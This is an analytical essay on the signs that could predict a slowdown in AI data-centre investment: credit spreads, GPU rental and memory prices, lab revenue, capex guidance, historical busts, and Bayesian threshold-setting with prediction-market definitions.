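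The weakest borrowers usually show strain first. CoreWeave borrows money to buy AI chips and rents them out. On 5 November the yearly cost of insuring its debt against default reached a record 1,267.9 basis points, or about $1.27m for every $10m of debt, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). If lenders got back 40% after a default, that price would cover the expected loss at a default chance of about 21% a year. The chance investors expect is lower, because sellers of this insurance also charge for taking the risk.

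Lenders can also change their terms without changing the interest rate. Brill finds that they increasingly want faster repayment, finished data centres instead of building sites, and stronger protection in leases. These terms could be the earliest warning, but lenders rarely publish them.

### Rental and memory prices

Rental prices are the most direct public evidence of whether customers want more computing than data centres can supply. In the week to 28 November, the price of Nvidia's B200 rose 4.7% to $9.52 an hour, while the more expensive B300 fell 5.7% to $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Prices of the older H100 and H200 also rose. Because the prices of two closely related chips moved about 5% in opposite directions, one week's change is weak evidence about demand.

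The choice of index matters even more. In mid-October, an index of actual transactions put the H100's rental price at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was 29% higher, at $3.53 (EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026)). A forecaster who switched from one to the other would record a large price change even if prices had stayed the same.

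Rental prices of old chips also fall when better chips come out, even if customers want as much computing as before. Suppose a new chip rents for $10 an hour and does four times the work of an old one. The old chip is then worth at most $2.50 an hour. If the next model also rents for $10 and does eight times the old chip's work, that chip is worth at most $1.25. A fall in the rental price of the newest chips is harder to explain this way.

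Cheaper computing can lead customers to use much more of it, so falling rental prices are most worrying when cloud companies' sales growth is also slowing.

Memory chips hold the data an AI chip is working on, so shortages can limit how many servers companies build. Soto and colleagues suggest watching Korean export prices, because Samsung and SK Hynix make about 70% of the world's DRAM, the most common type of memory chip. AllianceBernstein's *Proof Pending* (2026) warned in June that the rising cost of memory and processors threatened the return on AI investment. High memory prices can therefore reflect strong demand while making new data centres less profitable.

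Memory prices can fall because customers buy less or because factories produce more. If output rises while prices fall, new supply is the likely cause. If output falls too, customers have probably cut their orders. Most memory chips come from Asia, so Korean output figures are a better check than the Federal Reserve's index of American semiconductor production.

### Adoption surveys and the labs' sales

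The Census Bureau asks a sample of American firms every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. Soto and colleagues average four surveys at a time to reduce noise, so a slowdown would take a month or two to become clear. The survey is the most up-to-date official figure on AI customers, but it counts a firm whose staff occasionally open a chatbot the same as one that spends millions on AI. AT&T could cut the cost of its advanced AI tasks by more than half and still count as a user.

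The labs' revenue is a better measure of what customers spend. The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's run rate was about $50bn at the end of November, nearly 20% below its target. The run rate had been more than $40bn in August, so it grew by at most 25% in about three months, compared with an average of about 32% a quarter over the year to August.

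Growth of 25% a quarter would still multiply revenue by 2.4 in a year, far more than the industry needs. But OpenAI's suppliers are building for the plan it missed, and a company that expected to grow by 50% in a quarter needs less new capacity if it grows by 25%. Anthropic's sales rose by 47% between the second and third quarters, so some customers may have moved there from OpenAI. Anthropic's revenue is easier to follow than OpenAI's because Anthropic is now a listed company and has to publish its results every quarter.

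### Contracts, budgets and official statistics

The cloud companies' backlog grows whenever customers sign more in new contracts than the companies deliver, so it can keep growing for some time after signings start to fall. A single contract with an AI lab can also hide a decline among ordinary customers. New signings would be a better indicator, but outsiders can only estimate them from changes in backlog.

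Capex guidance comes from the people who decide the spending, but they can change their plans, and analysts' forecasts of capex have been very poor. In April 2025, after technology shares had fallen sharply, *Why Hyperscaler Capex Could Drop in 2026* (Jander, 2025) predicted a cut of 20–30% in 2026, based on past spending patterns. Capex is instead on course to roughly double that year. AllianceBernstein calculates that capex plans rose by 131% between May 2025 and May 2026.

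AllianceBernstein recommends watching the growth rate of capex instead of its level, which fits the accelerator effect. In June it estimated that growth had peaked at 85% in 2024 and would be 76% in 2026. The companies have since raised their plans, and their latest guidance implies 2026 growth of 83–88% from AllianceBernstein's 2025 figure. An apparent slowdown in the growth rate can therefore come from an estimate that is later revised.

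Capex also includes a lot besides AI. Soto and colleagues point out that servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of the value of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025. As hyperscalers rent more of their data centres, their capex covers less of the build-out.

Companies usually order chips well before delivery, so chip sales reflect decisions made several months earlier. Construction figures can give an earlier view because companies build a data centre before they fill it. Soto and colleagues suggest that if capex kept rising while construction starts levelled off, shortages might be delaying the build-out, or companies might be shifting money from buildings to software and running costs.

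Soto and colleagues estimate what this investment adds to economic growth by multiplying each category's share of GDP by its growth at an annual rate. If investment in computers is 1% of GDP and grows by 10% in a quarter, or 40% a year, it adds 0.4 percentage points to growth. They then adjust for trade. Official figures for trade in computers do not separate machines for businesses from machines for households, so they count only a fraction of computer trade, equal to the share of capital goods in total trade in capital and consumer goods.

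AI investment's contribution to economic growth fluctuates from quarter to quarter, partly because imports do. It can also shrink while investment is booming. AllianceBernstein expects AI capital spending to double between 2026 and 2030 while its contribution to growth roughly halves.

### Weak demand, a weak economy or tight funding

A slowdown in AI spending could start with AI's customers, the wider economy or lenders, and the consequences would differ. Rental prices, the labs' revenue and backlog mainly reflect demand for AI. Hiring, job openings and factory surveys reflect the wider economy, while credit spreads, loan terms and government bond yields reflect funding conditions. Share prices react to all three, so a fall in share prices would not be enough to identify the source.

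| AI demand | Economy | Funding | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | Easy | If capex still falls, shortages of power, permits or equipment are the likely cause |
| Weak | Strong | Easy | Customers do not need the capacity; capex falls within a few quarters |
| Strong | Weak | Easy | An ordinary recession; AI sales slow, but most building continues |
| Strong | Strong | Tight | Smaller cloud companies stop building first; computing stays scarce |
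| Strong | Weak | Tight | Projects stop for lack of money and may restart later |
| Weak | Strong | Tight | Lenders expect the revenue to arrive too late; refinancing becomes difficult |
| Weak | Weak | Easy | Customers cut AI along with everything else; a recovery would show whether they still want it |
| Weak | Weak | Tight | Each problem makes the others worse, and large losses are likely |

Real conditions are rarely this clear, but the table shows why a fall in capex should be read alongside rental prices. If capex falls while rental prices rise, companies want to build and can't, but if both fall, they have probably built too much.

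FutureSearch, a forecasting service, applied the same distinction in August 2026, shortly after Amazon, Microsoft and Google abandoned data centres costing billions of dollars because of local opposition. Its *Will there be a significant pullback in AI capital expenditures* (2026) attributes most of the cancellations to shortages of power, permits and equipment, and says companies were generally moving the money to other sites. An industry research firm's forecast of the capacity North American hyperscalers would build had changed by only about 1%.

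### How the signs performed in the past

In the telecoms bust, the earliest warning came from financial markets. The Nasdaq peaked in March 2000 and had halved by the end of the year. Over the same months, the spread on bonds from financially weak companies rose from about 5 percentage points to about 9. Technology investment did not fall until 2001.

Sales and order books gave almost no warning of the 2001 slump in internet equipment. Cisco, the largest maker, sold 55% more in the three months to January 2001 than a year earlier. In the next quarter its sales fell by 30%, and it wrote off more than $2bn of inventory. Customers had ordered more than they needed while equipment was scarce, to be sure of getting some, and they cancelled orders when the shortage ended. Cloud companies that are now short of capacity face a similar risk, although many of their contracts are harder to cancel.

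The cloud slowdown of 2022 and 2023 was a harder test of these signs because it was mild. Shares fell early, and credit spreads for weak companies nearly doubled to almost 6 percentage points by mid-2022, but no recession followed. Amazon's cloud backlog was falsely reassuring because it grew from about $100bn to $132bn in the year to mid-2023, while its cloud sales growth slowed to 12%.

Capex guidance gave a good indication of the size of the cut, but only late in the slowdown. In October 2022 Meta planned to spend $34–39bn in 2023. It lowered the plan several times, to $27–30bn by July 2023, when the slowdown in cloud sales was already more than a year old. It spent $28bn that year.

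The sell-off of October and November 2026 shows how much the combination matters. Higher interest rates had worried investors in the smaller cloud companies since late summer. The Nasdaq set a record on 6 October and then fell sharply several times. On 3 November the Democrats won control of Congress and many governorships, and many of their candidates had promised to limit data centre construction. Two days later the Nasdaq fell 5.5%, its largest one-day fall since April 2025, and an index of chip shares fell 12%.

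Amazon and Alphabet shares fell only 2.2% that day. Limits on new data centres would hurt chip sellers, but owners of existing data centres could charge more. UBS analysts estimated that pauses in construction threatened about 30% of the American capacity due to open in 2028. On Goldman's figures, state and local bans could affect about 45% of planned capacity.

Goldman's credit strategists warned that spreads would probably widen further by early December, slightly past their March high of 93 basis points for strong companies. Brill's figure of less than 80 suggests they narrowed instead, though Goldman and Brill may use different indexes. Share prices did much worse. By 27 November the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were heading for their worst November since 2008, according to The Korea Times' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026).

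The economy looked strong at first. American employers had 7.7 million job openings in October, the most since May 2024, and a survey of manufacturers showed an eleventh month of expansion in November (Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026)). Traders thought the Federal Reserve was almost certain to raise interest rates in December. But news came on 4 December that employers had cut a net 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000. Nvidia's shares fell about 8% that day, mostly over the same worries about AI's profits that OpenAI's missed target had deepened. More shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell (Newsday's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026)).

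Monthly job figures are often wrong by more than 100,000 either way, so one weak month does not show that the economy is weak. Most of the autumn's evidence fits strong demand, a fairly strong economy and tight funding for weaker borrowers. The main exception is OpenAI's missed target.

### Setting thresholds and updating

To avoid explaining away bad signs after they appear, a forecaster decides in advance what event to predict, which readings would count as evidence and how much each would matter. The event should be verifiable from public documents. One example is Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spending less on capex in 2027 than in 2026. The forecasting site Mantic has a question on the same four companies' combined spending, which it settles from their annual filings.

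Hyperscalers' capex fell in one of the six years from 2021 to 2026, so the starting probability of a fall in a given year could be about 17%. For 2027, 10% may be fairer, because analysts expect a large rise and the companies have already signed many of the contracts.

Suppose the forecaster expects a capex cut in 10 of 100 similar years. The forecaster also judges that a 25% fall over three months in rental prices for the newest chips would precede 60% of cuts and occur in 15% of the other years. The sign would then appear in 6 of the years with a cut and about 13.5 of the years without one. If it appears, the probability of a cut is therefore 6 out of 19.5, or 31%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to about 5%. These percentages are invented, but they show that even a good sign should not make the forecaster certain.

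Counting signs that share a cause as separate evidence overstates the probability of a slowdown. Suppose AI investment has a 10% chance of being cut, and AI shares fall 20% before 80% of cuts and in 30% of other years. Such a fall would raise the probability of a cut to about 23%. If credit spreads were equally informative and the forecaster treated them as independent evidence, the probability would reach 44%. But if the same bad news moved both, the probability would be much closer to 23%.

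The odds that a prediction market gives for an AI slowdown depend on how it defines one. On Polymarket, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, traders put the chance of the AI bubble bursting by the end of 2026 at 6% on 10 October (24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026)). Under the rules, given in Accrue's *AI bubble burst by...?*, at least three listed events must happen within 90 days. The events include a 50% fall in Nvidia's shares from their peak, a 40% fall in a fund of chip shares, the bankruptcy of OpenAI or Anthropic, and a rental price of $1 or less for Nvidia's H100 chip. Capital spending could fall by a fifth without meeting these conditions, and the H100's rental price could fall to $1 simply because the chip is getting old.

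In August, FutureSearch estimated a 13% chance of a significant capex pullback by the end of 2026. One way to meet its definition was two consecutive quarterly declines, but that was no longer possible by the deadline because the companies would not report fourth-quarter spending until 2027. Much of the 13% came from the risk that someone would count cancelled projects as a pullback.

Fixed dollar thresholds can also go out of date in an industry that grows this fast, so a percentage fall from a recent peak works better. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, by Remmelt and Marcus (not the psychologist Gary Marcus), describes a bet of $5,000 against $25,000 on a crash by the end of 2026, which is fair if the chance is about 17%. A crash required two of three things: yearly revenue below $1.6bn at OpenAI, yearly revenue below $400m at Anthropic, or quarterly data centre sales below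 $8.5bn at Nvidia. OpenAI's run rate could now fall by 95% without reaching its threshold.

Market odds can also show how low a price would have to be to count as a surprise. In early December traders gave a 67% chance that the H200, an Nvidia chip from 2024, would rent for more than $6 an hour on average that month, and a 99% chance of more than $5, according to Macro Markets. An average of $5.80 would mean little, but one below $5 would be a surprise.

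The same method applies to OpenAI's missed target. Labs set ambitious targets and often miss them, so a 20% miss might come before 70% of capex cuts but also in 35% of years not followed by a cut. That would raise a 10% forecast of a cut to about 18%. Anthropic's rapid growth would bring the forecast back down.
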